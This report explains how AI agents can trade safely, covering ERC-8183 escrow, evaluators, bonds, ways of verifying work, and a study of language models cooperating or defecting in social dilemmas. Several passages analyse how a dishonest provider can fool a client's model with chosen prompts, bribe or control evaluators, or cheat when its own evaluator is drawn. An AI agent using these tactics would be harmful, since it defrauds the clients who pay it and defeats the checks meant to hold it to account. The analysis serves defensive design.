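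A prediction may be good enough. In the translation deal, the client gains on average from paying if the chance of delivery is above 50%, and the best SPARC score was well above that. But a dishonest provider can choose the prompt that the client reads. If it knows which model the client uses, it can test thousands of prompts on its own copy until it finds one that the model wrongly judges to be cooperative.

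Publishing the weights would also let competitors copy what may be the translation company's most valuable asset. A client could run them privately and try out offers until it found the lowest price the agent would accept. Even with the weights published, the agent's behavior would also depend on its instructions, memory and tools. A company could publish an honest model and privately instruct it to skip the work on prepaid orders.

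It is easier to leave the model out of the commitment and commit only to a short program that the model writes or chooses, as Kimi K2 did. If the program is a smart contract that holds the client's 10 dollars, both agents can read the rule that decides who gets the money, and the company can keep its weights secret. The contract still needs a way to check whether the translation has arrived and is any good.

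## Escrow, evaluators and bonds

A smart contract can hold the client's 10 dollars, but it cannot assess the quality of a translation. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) assigns that judgment to an evaluator. Each job has exactly one evaluator, which can be a company, another smart contract or the client itself.

### From an open job to payment

The research agent, as client, opens a job by sending the contract a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. It can name the translation agent as provider immediately or choose a provider later, for instance after collecting bids. Either agent can set the price. When the client funds the job, it also sends the price it expects. The contract rejects the payment if that differs from the set price, so the provider cannot raise the price just before the client pays. When the translation is ready, the provider submits a reference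 to it, such as a hash of the English text, and the evaluator gives a verdict.

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What happens to the 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to funded** | Client | Moves into the contract |
| **Open to rejected** | Client | Never left the client |
| **Funded to submitted** | Provider | Stays in the contract |
| **Funded to rejected** | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
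| **Submitted to completed** | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, minus any fees |
| **Submitted to rejected** | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| **Funded or submitted to expired** | Anyone, after the deadline | Returns to the client |

Only the evaluator can release the money, so the translation agent can no longer take it and send nothing. If the translation agent disappears, the research agent gets its 10 dollars back after the deadline. Once the job is funded, the research agent cannot withdraw the money, which prevents it from taking the text and refusing to pay. It can still cancel an open job at no cost, so a sensible provider does no work until the money is in the contract.

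With an honest, competent and punctual evaluator, escrow gives the client the conditional commitment that resolves the prisoner's dilemma.

The standard dates from February 2026 and is still a draft, but developers are already using it. CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, has run its own version on Base since April. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, its developer advised users to keep less than 100 dollars in each wallet until outsiders had audited the code. BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) describes another version, with a separate layer that routes jobs to evaluators. According to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a position paper from a project that plans to guarantee such jobs, the busiest ledger of agent jobs on Base records events in exactly the standard's format. But much of the testing that participants report in the thread was on test networks with worthless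 tokens.

The sample contract printed with the standard differs from the standard's text. It lets only the provider set the price, and it omits the price check at funding. It also lets an administrator replace the code and raise the fees to as much as 100% of the payment, even on jobs that clients have already funded. Anyone who uses a copy therefore has to trust its administrator as well as the evaluator.

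### When the evaluator is biased, late or bought

An early question in the *ERC-8183* thread was why the client could not release the money itself, which would be faster and more private. The reply was that it can if it is also the evaluator. But the client can then also take the translation, reject it and collect a refund, which gives the client 3 points and the provider 0, as if there were no escrow. A provider can refuse jobs in which the client and evaluator share an address, but the client can easily use a second one.

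The provider can try the same trick by also controlling the evaluator's address, as a participant in the *ERC-8183* thread described. The job runs to completion, the provider collects the money, and the client receives nothing. The blockchain records a successful job, so the fraud may even improve the provider's reputation. The client chooses the evaluator, so the provider must first persuade the client to accept the address it controls. Another participant replied that a contract can check whether two addresses differ but not whether their owners do, which is the Sybil problem again.

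An evaluator can also harm the provider by doing nothing. Once the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider delivered a perfect translation days earlier. A dishonest client might pay the evaluator not to act, but an evaluator can also miss the deadline by accident. Demsys, which develops a test version of the standard, acknowledged in the *ERC-8183* thread that it had set a two-hour deadline on two jobs that people had to review, and both expired before the evaluator acted. In the same thread, CardZero's developer suggested that wallets refuse to fund any job due in less than a day.

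yongqjn's *feat* (2026), a pending set of changes to the project's code and text, would write into the standard a grace period that the code already contains. The client could then reclaim the money for submitted work only after the evaluator had had some extra time. A client would still win if the evaluator stayed silent throughout. One critic in the *ERC-8183* thread would reverse the default and pay the provider unless somebody objects, because disputes should be rare in a healthy market. That would save work in most cases, but the provider would then gain from silence, and a research group that cannot read Japanese might not notice a bad translation in time.

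A bribe can profit both the party that offers it and the evaluator that takes it. The translation agent saves 5 dollars in computing by doing no work. If it gives the evaluator half of that to approve an empty file, each gains 2.50 dollars and the client loses 10. The client can afford a larger bribe, because a false rejection saves it the full price. Honest evaluation pays much less. Under a fee schedule that Demsys proposed in the *ERC-8183* thread, an evaluator would earn 2 cents on a 5-dollar job, which implies 4 cents on the translation.

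The sample contract adds another bias by paying the evaluator a fee only when it marks a job complete. Demsys argued that evaluators do the same work whatever they decide, and proposed charging the fee on rejections too. The client would then get back slightly less than it deposited, but the evaluator would have no financial reason to prefer either verdict.

### Random selection and appeals

Demsys also wants to take the choice of evaluator away from the client. As it explained in the *ERC-8183* thread, candidates deposit tokens and wait at least a day. The contract then picks one at random, with better odds for those that deposit more. An evaluator can lose its deposit for a provably wrong verdict. A participant in the thread suggests that if the contract picks the provider's own address, it should exclude that address and draw again, up to about three times.

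Random selection makes collusion harder, but an operator can still cheat if it learns who the evaluator is before doing the work. Demsys's contract announces the evaluator when the client funds the job. An operator that holds 10% of all deposits through other addresses can therefore do honest work on nine jobs out of ten and send nothing on the tenth, when its own evaluator is selected. If the contract selected the evaluator after submission, the operator would have to decide whether to cheat before knowing who would judge the work. A small pool of evaluators is also easy for one operator to dominate, and Demsys disclosed that its first two evaluators were both its own.

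An honest evaluator may be unable to judge the work. In one test, an evaluator called Agent Health Monitor scored the provider's wallet history. The wallet had none, so the evaluator returned a grade of D, with its confidence marked as insufficient. It still approved the job, on the grounds that missing data was not evidence of bad work. Even if the wallet had a history, it would have been weak evidence of whether the provider had done this particular job.

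Demsys then asked in the *ERC-8183* thread whether evaluators should be able to abstain. Agent Health Monitor's developer objected that the next evaluator might abstain too, and that evaluators would abstain to avoid difficult work. The two agreed to keep just two verdicts and let evaluators publish their doubts separately. If an evaluator approves work despite doubts, the provider still gets the full payment, and the client bears the loss if the work is bad.

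ERC-8183 does not allow appeals. A critic in the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that a provider cannot correct even a small mistake after a rejection, but that a rival escrow system, Alkahest, lets providers try again until the deadline. *ERC-8210*, a companion proposal, would let an agent lock up collateral for a job and let the injured party claim against it, including for an evaluator's error. Somebody would still have to decide those claims. An appeal makes corruption more expensive, because a cheat has to bribe two judges instead of one, but it delays payment and adds another fee.

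### How large the bond must be

A provider that does no work and submits an empty file loses nothing if the evaluator rejects the file. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread therefore proposed that providers also post a bond, a deposit they would lose if the evaluator found that they broke the rules.

Let *P* be the price, *c* the cost of honest work, *B* the bond and *q* the probability that the evaluator catches bad work. Suppose for now that bad work costs nothing to produce and that the evaluator always accepts good work. An honest provider earns *P* − *c*. A cheat keeps the price with probability 1 − *q* and loses the bond with probability *q*. Honesty pays at least as well if

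*P* − *c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*P* − *qB*

Rearranging gives *q*(*P* + *B*) ≥ *c*, and therefore

*B* ≥ *c*/*q* − *P*

Suppose the translation agent proofreads its text, which raises the cost of honest work from 5 dollars to 6, while the price stays at 10 dollars. If the evaluator catches 30% of bad translations, the bond has to be at least 6/0.3 − 10 = 10 dollars. If it catches only 10%, the minimum rises to 6/0.1 − 10 = 50 dollars. If it catches 60% or more, escrow alone is enough.

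Evaluators also reject good work by mistake. If they do so with probability *w*, an honest provider sometimes loses both its payment and its bond, and the condition becomes

*B* ≥ *c*/(*q* − *w*) − *P*

With *q* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.05, the bond rises from 10 to 14 dollars, and the honest provider's average profit falls from 4 dollars to 2.80. With *q* = 0.1, the bond rises from 50 to 110 dollars. An honest provider would then lose an average of 2 dollars per job, so it would refuse the work unless the client paid at least 12 dollars. A large bond is therefore a poor substitute for a competent evaluator, and if the evaluator rejects good work as often as bad work, no bond can make honest work more profitable than cheating.

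The bond also ties up the provider's money. At 10% a year, locking up 50 dollars for a week costs about 10 cents, which is small next to a profit of 4 dollars. The difficulty is having enough money to post the bond. A company that completes 10,000 such jobs a year has about 190 open at any time and needs some 9,600 dollars for their bonds. A student needs 50 dollars before accepting a first 10-dollar order. Both are reasons to choose the smallest bond that works, as Gatta and colleagues recommend for stakes in their reputation model.

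Evaluators need bonds for the same reason. A provider would pay a bribe of up to 6 dollars to avoid 6 dollars of work. If a corrupt verdict is discovered one time in ten, the evaluator has to risk at least 60 dollars on that job to make the bribe unattractive. A single deposit of 60 dollars does not protect ten jobs at once, because the evaluator could take ten bribes and lose the deposit only once.

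There is little evidence on how bonds work in practice. The participant who proposed them runs Idios, a small marketplace where both sides post money. He first wrote that this had led to far fewer disputes, then corrected himself in the *ERC-8183* thread, saying that he expected the design to reduce disputes but had too few jobs to measure the effect.

Developers also disagree about who should get a forfeited bond. According to Moonbeam, most current proposals destroy it. Moonbeam would instead pay it to the client, up to the amount of damage a judge finds. A refund returns the client's 10 dollars but doesn't cover its losses from not having the translation on time. Compensation could make clients more willing to hire strangers, but it also makes false complaints more profitable. A client that controls the evaluator could keep the translation, get its 10 dollars back and collect a 50-dollar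 bond too. The cap on damages prevents this only if someone the client doesn't control assesses the damage. Destroying the bond deters the provider equally well, and the client can't collect the bond by lying.

### Ways to judge the work

The bond calculation treats *q* as given, but *q* depends on how the evaluator checks the work. ERC-8183 does not specify a method, and the available methods suit different tasks.

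| Method | What it can judge | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted party** | Anything the party understands, including style | That party's honesty and skill |
| **Panel with stakes** | The same, if most members understand the work | An honest majority of independent members |
| **Running the task again** | Work that gives the same result every time | A checker that really does the work |
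| **Challenge period with step-by-step dispute** | Exact computations | One honest challenger who acts in time |
| **Cryptographic proof** | Computations small enough to prove affordably | The proof system and the program's code |

CardZero acts as a trusted party and offers three kinds of check. A person can inspect the work and press a button, or a program can test whether a file has the format the client asked for or whether a web service responds correctly. The automatic checks would reject an empty file but accept a fluent translation that reversed the original report's findings.

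A panel removes the dependence on one judge. On Idios, arbitrators post a bond, and a dispute ends when more than half of the registered arbitrators agree. Those who voted with the winning side share the fee. If the arbitrators do not reach a majority in time, each party gets its own money back, but the client that filed the dispute loses the fee. In *ERC-8033*, a related proposal on Ethereum's standards site, several agents post bonds and answer a question separately, and judge agents then combine their answers.

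Paying members who vote with the majority encourages them to vote as they expect others to, whether or not they have read the text. Idios also gives its arbitrators little information. A vote records only which side the arbitrator chose, and the evidence is shared outside the contract. Idios's developer conceded that without a factual record, arbitrators "guess expensively".

A panel of language models does not necessarily provide independent opinions, and adding more models will not expose a blind spot they all share. ThoughtProof, which sells verification by multiple models, reported an experiment in the *ERC-8183* thread in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat judged 100 prompts. They agreed on 49 of the 50 clear cases and 40 of the 50 difficult ones. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were almost equally strict, so the panel effectively had two levels of strictness instead of three.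 The result is limited because the company wrote the difficult prompts itself and gave every model the same instructions.

Running the task again works for a calculation that always gives the same answer, but it works poorly for a language model, which may translate the same page differently each time. Somebody then has to judge whether the differences matter. Each rerun also costs another 5 dollars in computing. Repeating one job in ten at random lowers the average cost to 50 cents per job, but *q* then cannot exceed 0.1 and the bond has to be at least 50 dollars.

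A challenge period removes the need to check every job. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), a provider posts a bond and publishes its result with evidence. Anyone can then post a bond and try to show that the result is false. If nobody succeeds before the period ends, the result stands.

For an exact computation, the blockchain can settle a challenge without repeating all the work. The two sides compare their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one instruction remains, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion instructions. A smart contract then runs that instruction to determine which side is right.

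L2BEAT, a site that analyses blockchain systems, describes such a procedure on its page about Base. On Base, the winner takes the loser's whole stake, so one operator can play both sides and lose nothing. The method also needs someone to repeat the computation and notice the error. If cheating is rare, challengers seldom win anything and may stop checking. For the translation, the procedure could at most prove that the provider ran the agreed program on the Japanese text, not that the result was good.

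A cryptographic proof establishes the same fact without waiting for a challenge. A post on a Bitcoin developers' mailing list, *Accountable Computing On-Chain Contracts for AI Agents Supervision*, describes a payment that the recipient can collect only by showing that it ran a given function on given inputs. Another Ethereum draft, ERC-8274, would standardise how contracts request such checks. In August 2026, developers in the *ERC-8183* thread agreed to keep the two verdicts unchanged and have a separate program check the proof before settlement. Hardware attestation can also show which program ran, if the client trusts the manufacturer.

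Only people or models that can compare the Japanese and English texts can judge the translation itself. An evaluator can check just a random sample of pages, which will usually catch a provider that did no work but may miss one serious mistake in a long report.

### The Validation Registry

ERC-8004's Validation Registry was meant to give these methods a common interface. In the published draft, the translation agent's owner names a validator and links to whatever the validator needs for the check. The validator then records a score from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence. A panel, a company that repeats the work and a contract that verifies proofs could all record results this way. An agent can state in its registration file which kinds of assurance it supports. The sample file in ERC-8004 lists reputation, financial stakes and hardware attestation.

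Crapis and colleagues suggest connecting the registry to escrow. A validator would post its finding, and a smart contract acting as evaluator would read it and release or refund the 10 dollars. Other contracts could reuse the finding, for example to set the size of the agent's next bond.

The registry would leave clients to decide which validators to trust, just as they now have to choose among reviewers. The provider's owner chooses the validator, so the owner could name a second address of its own and give itself a score of 100. The draft also leaves deposits and penalties to each validator's own system.

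The developers had withdrawn the registry for rework, and the official deployment still lacked it in September 2026. Until it returns, an ERC-8183 evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons to its verdict, but the standard does not specify what those reasons must contain. The hash is useful only if others can obtain the hashed file. In a Demsys test, the evaluator could not retrieve the work it had to judge, so it rejected the job and the participants ran it again.

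### Payments too small for escrow

An escrowed job normally takes at least five blockchain transactions to create the job, set the price, fund it, submit the work and give the verdict. At the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues measured for x402 payments, five transactions cost 8.5 cents. That adds less than 1% to the cost of a 10-dollar translation but is more than eight times the price of a one-cent database query. Evaluators have costs too. Agent Health Monitor makes more than 30 data requests to score one wallet, according to its developer in the *ERC-8183* thread, and Demsys raised its minimum job to 1 dollar so that evaluators could at least cover their transaction fees.

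For a single one-cent query, the client can pay in advance through x402, accept the risk, and stop buying after the first bad answer. This limits each client's loss but not a dishonest seller's total income, since the seller can take one cent from each of a million clients.

Platforms often use prepaid credits for frequent small purchases. The client might deposit 10 dollars, and the platform would deduct a cent per query from a balance kept in its own database. Clients therefore have to trust the platform with their balance. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a developer's account of running a job market for agents, recommends settling such credits in batches and keeping escrow for larger jobs.

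A payment channel removes most of the need for that trust. The client locks 10 dollars in a smart contract. With each query it signs a new message that raises the total the provider may collect by one cent. These messages cost nothing to send, and the provider submits only the last one to the blockchain. A thousand queries then need about two transactions, or 3.4 cents in fees at the same rate. If the provider stops answering, the client stops signing, so neither side risks much more than a cent. *ERC-8203* proposes a common interface for such arrangements and argues that they suit agents better than people, because agents are always online and can sign automatically. A channel is worth opening only for repeated purchases from the same provider or through a shared intermediary.

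Larger jobs can also be paid for in small steps. The changes proposed by yongqjn would let a client release part of an escrowed payment before the job is finished. If the translation agent delivered the report in ten parts and received 1 dollar for each, it would never have more than about a tenth of its work unpaid. The client could check each part before paying for it, although the agent could still do the easy chapters well and abandon the hard ones.

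## Repeated play, mediators and payment contracts

Paying for a report in ten parts also gives both sides a reason to continue, because an agent that cheats on the third part loses its profit on the remaining seven. Game theorists have long studied this kind of repetition and other changes to the prisoner's dilemma that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four such changes with language models as the players: repetition, reputation, mediators and payment contracts. All four leave players free to defect, and none adds points from outside the game.

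Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the translation deal. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

### Playing again with the same partner

Suppose the research agent and the translation agent play this game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both follow a rule known as grim trigger, under which they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 points a round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. An agent that defects immediately gets 3 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

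2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another round is 80%, the game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent can expect 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they know it is the tenth, nothing deters either from defecting in that round. Because both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, nothing deters them from defecting in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

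Grim trigger also has the drawback that one payment lost through a software fault would end cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, which did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With these payoffs it also deters defection once δ reaches one half, but an agent that has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the other player defects.

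### Changing partners

Many agents deal with each other only once, so the victim of a cheat often has no later chance to retaliate. Other agents can retaliate instead if they know what happened. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse indirect reciprocity with a game in which a donor can give up *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The players then swap roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice.

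If only the two participants see what the donor did, selfish players never give. If everyone sees it and the game has no known end, giving can be an equilibrium as long as the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. In the translation game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other gains 2, so the threshold is again one half.

Punishing a cheat can damage the punisher's own reputation. Suppose a provider cheated somebody last week and now deals with the research agent, which is supposed to punish it by withholding payment. If the research agent does so, its record will show a defection, and another provider that reads only this record will take the research agent for a cheat. If the research agent pays to protect its record, the cheat goes unpunished. Game theorists call agents that leave punishment to others second-order free riders.

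A more careful rule solves this in theory. An agent loses its good standing only if it defects against a partner in good standing, so the research agent can punish a cheat without losing its own. But to apply the rule, a reader must know the standing of the research agent's partners, which depends on the standing of their earlier partners, and so on. Forged feedback anywhere in this chain could make a justified punishment look like fraud. Honest disagreement is also a problem. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues in which well-known rules of this kind could become unstable when observers had private, noisy information and reached different verdicts.

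### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator here is a third party that chooses an action for any player that asks it to, following a rule published in advance. In the translation deal, each agent could then cooperate, defect or delegate to the mediator. The rule could be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| | Provider translates | Provider sends nothing | Provider delegates |
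|---|---|---|---|
| **Client pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Client does not pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Client delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives the client at least as much as either alternative, whatever the provider does, and the same is true for the provider. Neither has to trust the other, because the mediator cooperates for one agent only if the other has also delegated. Programs can make the same conditional commitment by reading each other's code, but here both agents rely on one public rule.

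The client and the provider both have to trust the mediator, which needs control over both sides of the deal. A smart contract can pay on the client's behalf, but it cannot translate a report on the provider's. The mediator would probably have to be a platform that either runs the provider's software or receives the finished translation and exchanges it for the client's money.

### Paying the victim

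Under a payment contract, each agent chooses its own action, and the agents then transfer money between themselves. Suppose the two agents can transfer points and agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 1.5 points.

| | Provider translates | Provider sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Client pays** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Client does not pay** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If the other agent defects, it gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1 point. If each point is worth 10 dollars, the equivalent payment is 15 dollars from whichever agent defects.

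Neither player pays if both cooperate. Contracts that reward cooperation, by contrast, require payments even then. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which such rewards make cooperation an equilibrium but leave one player with less than 6 points, compared with 7 from mutual cooperation without the contract. That player still signs, because mutual defection would give it only 3.

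### Offers that one side can make alone

The contract above requires both agents to agree. Jackson and Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005) that cooperation can fail if each agent instead makes a binding promise of its own, such as "I will pay you 2 points if you cooperate", even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce.

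In the paper's main example, two players decide whether to contribute to something they share. Each gets 2 points if both contribute and 0 if neither does. A lone contributor loses 1 point and the other player gets 4. If each promises to give the other 2 points for contributing, neither can gain by holding back, so both contributing is an equilibrium.

But the first player can do better by instead promising the second player slightly more than 1 point for every contribution that either of them makes. The only equilibrium is then for the second player to contribute alone. The first player gets almost 3 points instead of 2, and the second gets almost nothing. Either player can do this, so the two helpful promises do not last, and Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of the whole process is inefficient.

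Tewolde and colleagues cite this result as showing that one-sided promises cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether they can depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who wants to defect while the other cooperates must promise the other slightly more than 1 point, which leaves the defector with slightly less than 2. No other promise earns more than 2 either, so two matching promises of 1 point are stable in this version.

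One-sided promises can also eliminate a good outcome that players could reach without them. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium of a two-player game survives only if each player gets at least as much from it as they could get by being the only one allowed to make promises. In one of their games, the best equilibrium gives each player 2 points, but either could get 3 by being the only one to promise, so the equilibrium does not survive.

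Promising in small steps can prevent this. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), players can add only a limited amount to their promises in each round, and any player can end the promising phase. For example, a joint project would give the first player 10 points and cost the second 3, while both get 0 without it. The first player promises 1 point per round, payable if the project goes ahead. After six rounds the project would give them 4 and 3 points, so they stop promising and carry it out. If either departs from this plan, the promising ends and both abandon the project. Without the limit, a single large promise could change the game so much that abandoning the project was no longer an equilibrium, and the threat to abandon it would not be credible.

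Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the greatest possible total in which every player does better than in the original equilibrium. The procedure does not specify which of these divisions to choose, so Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default, such as an equal split of the gain.

### The smallest share that resolves a dilemma

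A contract that penalises defection must specify what counts as defection, which is hard when the defection is something like a careless translation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents instead commit to giving each other fixed shares of whatever they earn. They ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains a dominant strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the other. If both cooperate, each still gets 2 points. A lone defector keeps 3*s*, so it has no reason to defect if 3*s* ≤ 2. An agent whose partner defects gets 3(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate if 3(1 − *s*) ≥ 1. Both conditions give *s* ≤ 2/3. Each agent therefore has to give away at least a third of its reward, which for a lone defector is 1 point, the same minimum as in the payment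 contract.

Members of larger groups may have to share far more of their earnings. Suppose each member of a group can put 1 point into a common pool that grows by half and is then divided equally. In a group of three, a contributor gets back only half a point. If everyone keeps a share *s* of their earnings and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing is worthwhile only if *s* is at most 1/2. In a group of thirty at the same growth rate, the limit is 1/20, so members would have to give away at least 95% of their earnings. Willis and colleagues find that the effect of group size depends on how members influence one another, and that in some games a suitable pattern of transfers keeps the share they must give away from rising as the group grows.

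The agents make the agreement once, before play, and need no shared history. But they must be able to observe each other's rewards. The translation agent's revenue is visible on a blockchain, but the translation's value to the research group is not, and the group would have a reason to understate it.

### What theory promises for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers the four mechanisms. If a game has an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other combination of actions, each mechanism can support the payoffs of the better combination in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would want to depart from its strategy at any point, even after someone has deviated. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the full history of partners and their partners.

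In each proof, the players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome and return to the bad equilibrium if anyone deviates. With a mediator, for example, every player proposes the rule that the mediator cooperates when all delegate, votes only for that rule, and defects if a different one wins.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the theorem does not rule it out. If the research agent expects the translation agent to refuse every contract, it gains nothing by signing one itself. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real agents reach the good equilibrium.

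### The experiment

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they count as two models because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the prompts, they told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models would not simply recognise a famous game.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices between 2 and 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The public goods game is the three-member pool described above. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who can share the returns or keep them. Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism except reputation, where partners changed at random. In total, the models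 made more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed only a partner's past actions and their results, while the other also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners. The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 means everybody defected and 1 means everybody cooperated.

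| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, longer chain** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
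| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Payment contract** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts had the highest average and varied least between games. Repetition worked well in two games and poorly in the other two, so its average of 0.59 is not typical of any of the four. Results from the prisoner's dilemma may also make the models look better than they are, since Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game is common in the models' training data.

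The last column shows what might happen if users switched to the models that earned most. The test starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps. In each step, models that earn more than average against the current population gain share, and the others lose it. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and the average fell to 0.02. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, selection removed the models that handled the mechanism badly. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.24 with mediators in the original population, while Claude and the two Gemini models scored about 0.86. Reputation has no figure because its payoffs came from changing groups of partners and could not be assigned to fixed pairings.

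The near-perfect scores show that defecting gave no advantage among these six models. Defecting might still benefit a model built to exploit the mechanisms, but none of the six was built to do so, and selection could not introduce new ones.

### Why reputation did worst

According to the theorem, reputation can support cooperation as well as the other mechanisms can, but only if agents see the complete history. The experiment showed them only three rounds. For a history that short, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker result, in which agents may threaten punishments they would not want to carry out. The short history may partly explain reputation's weaker performance, but repetition had the same three-round limit and did much better.

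The models also did not practise indirect reciprocity. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. Agents were therefore punished for defecting but gained little by cooperating. A few early defections could spread, because agents that punished a defector acquired bad records themselves. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models failed to cooperate in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before any agent had a record.

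The longer chain of histories lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, although the extra information should have helped to separate punishers from cheats. The models may have been poor at using it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall erodes cooperation in language-model agents. More surprisingly, raising the chance of another round seemed to reduce cooperation, although it should have the opposite effect. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 points at a 70% chance to 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%.

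Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation by letting agents talk about each other. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Six of the eight models never gave anything without these messages, but with them all eight gave between 60% and 100% of the time. Models built for reasoning gave when a good reputation would benefit them later and mostly refused when the game had a known end. Stronger reasoning did not make models less cooperative in general.

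A message can convey a judgement that a bare record leaves out, for instance that the donor refused to help a known cheat. When the researchers replaced the messages with a single positive or negative mark, several models cooperated less, and cooperation fell sharply if nobody told the agents which mark was good. The results are not directly comparable with *CoopEval*, because the game was simpler and had a very high discount factor of 0.99.

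Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the messages against their own experience. An operator that can create thousands of identities would be a much harder test than two attackers. An agent new to a market also has no experience to check messages against.

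### Models as authors of the rules

In *CoopEval*, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one. For a mediator, the player stated which action it would take for each possible number of delegating players. For a contract, the player stated how much a player would receive or pay for each action. The players then approved as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player also signed it, which prevents the one-sided manipulation that Jackson and Wilkie describe.

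Delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. They did so less often in the trust game, where the two players have different roles. Claude's contracts worked there 83% of the time and the other models' 50% to 67%.

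Only one proposal wins, so a group can succeed with one competent author if the other players recognise a good rule, which they usually did. In most settings, at least one proposal got unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players signed the winning contract even more often.

Contracts did better than mediators in the original population mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Players are less likely to make this mistake under a signed contract, because they only have to compare two payoffs. But contracts can shift money between players. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, so some of its gain came from other players.

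### Markets with fewer guarantees

*CoopEval* assumes fixed identities, perfect enforcement and known payoffs. Under reputation, every agent has a permanent number and an accurate history. Mediators always follow their published rule, contract payments always arrive, and the prompts list both sides' exact payoffs. A translation market provides none of this by default. Grim trigger does not deter a provider that can change its name at will, and a payment contract needs an evaluator to establish who defected.

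Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since overtaken the six models. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of the kind GPT-4o made, but they may also be better at finding loopholes in a contract.

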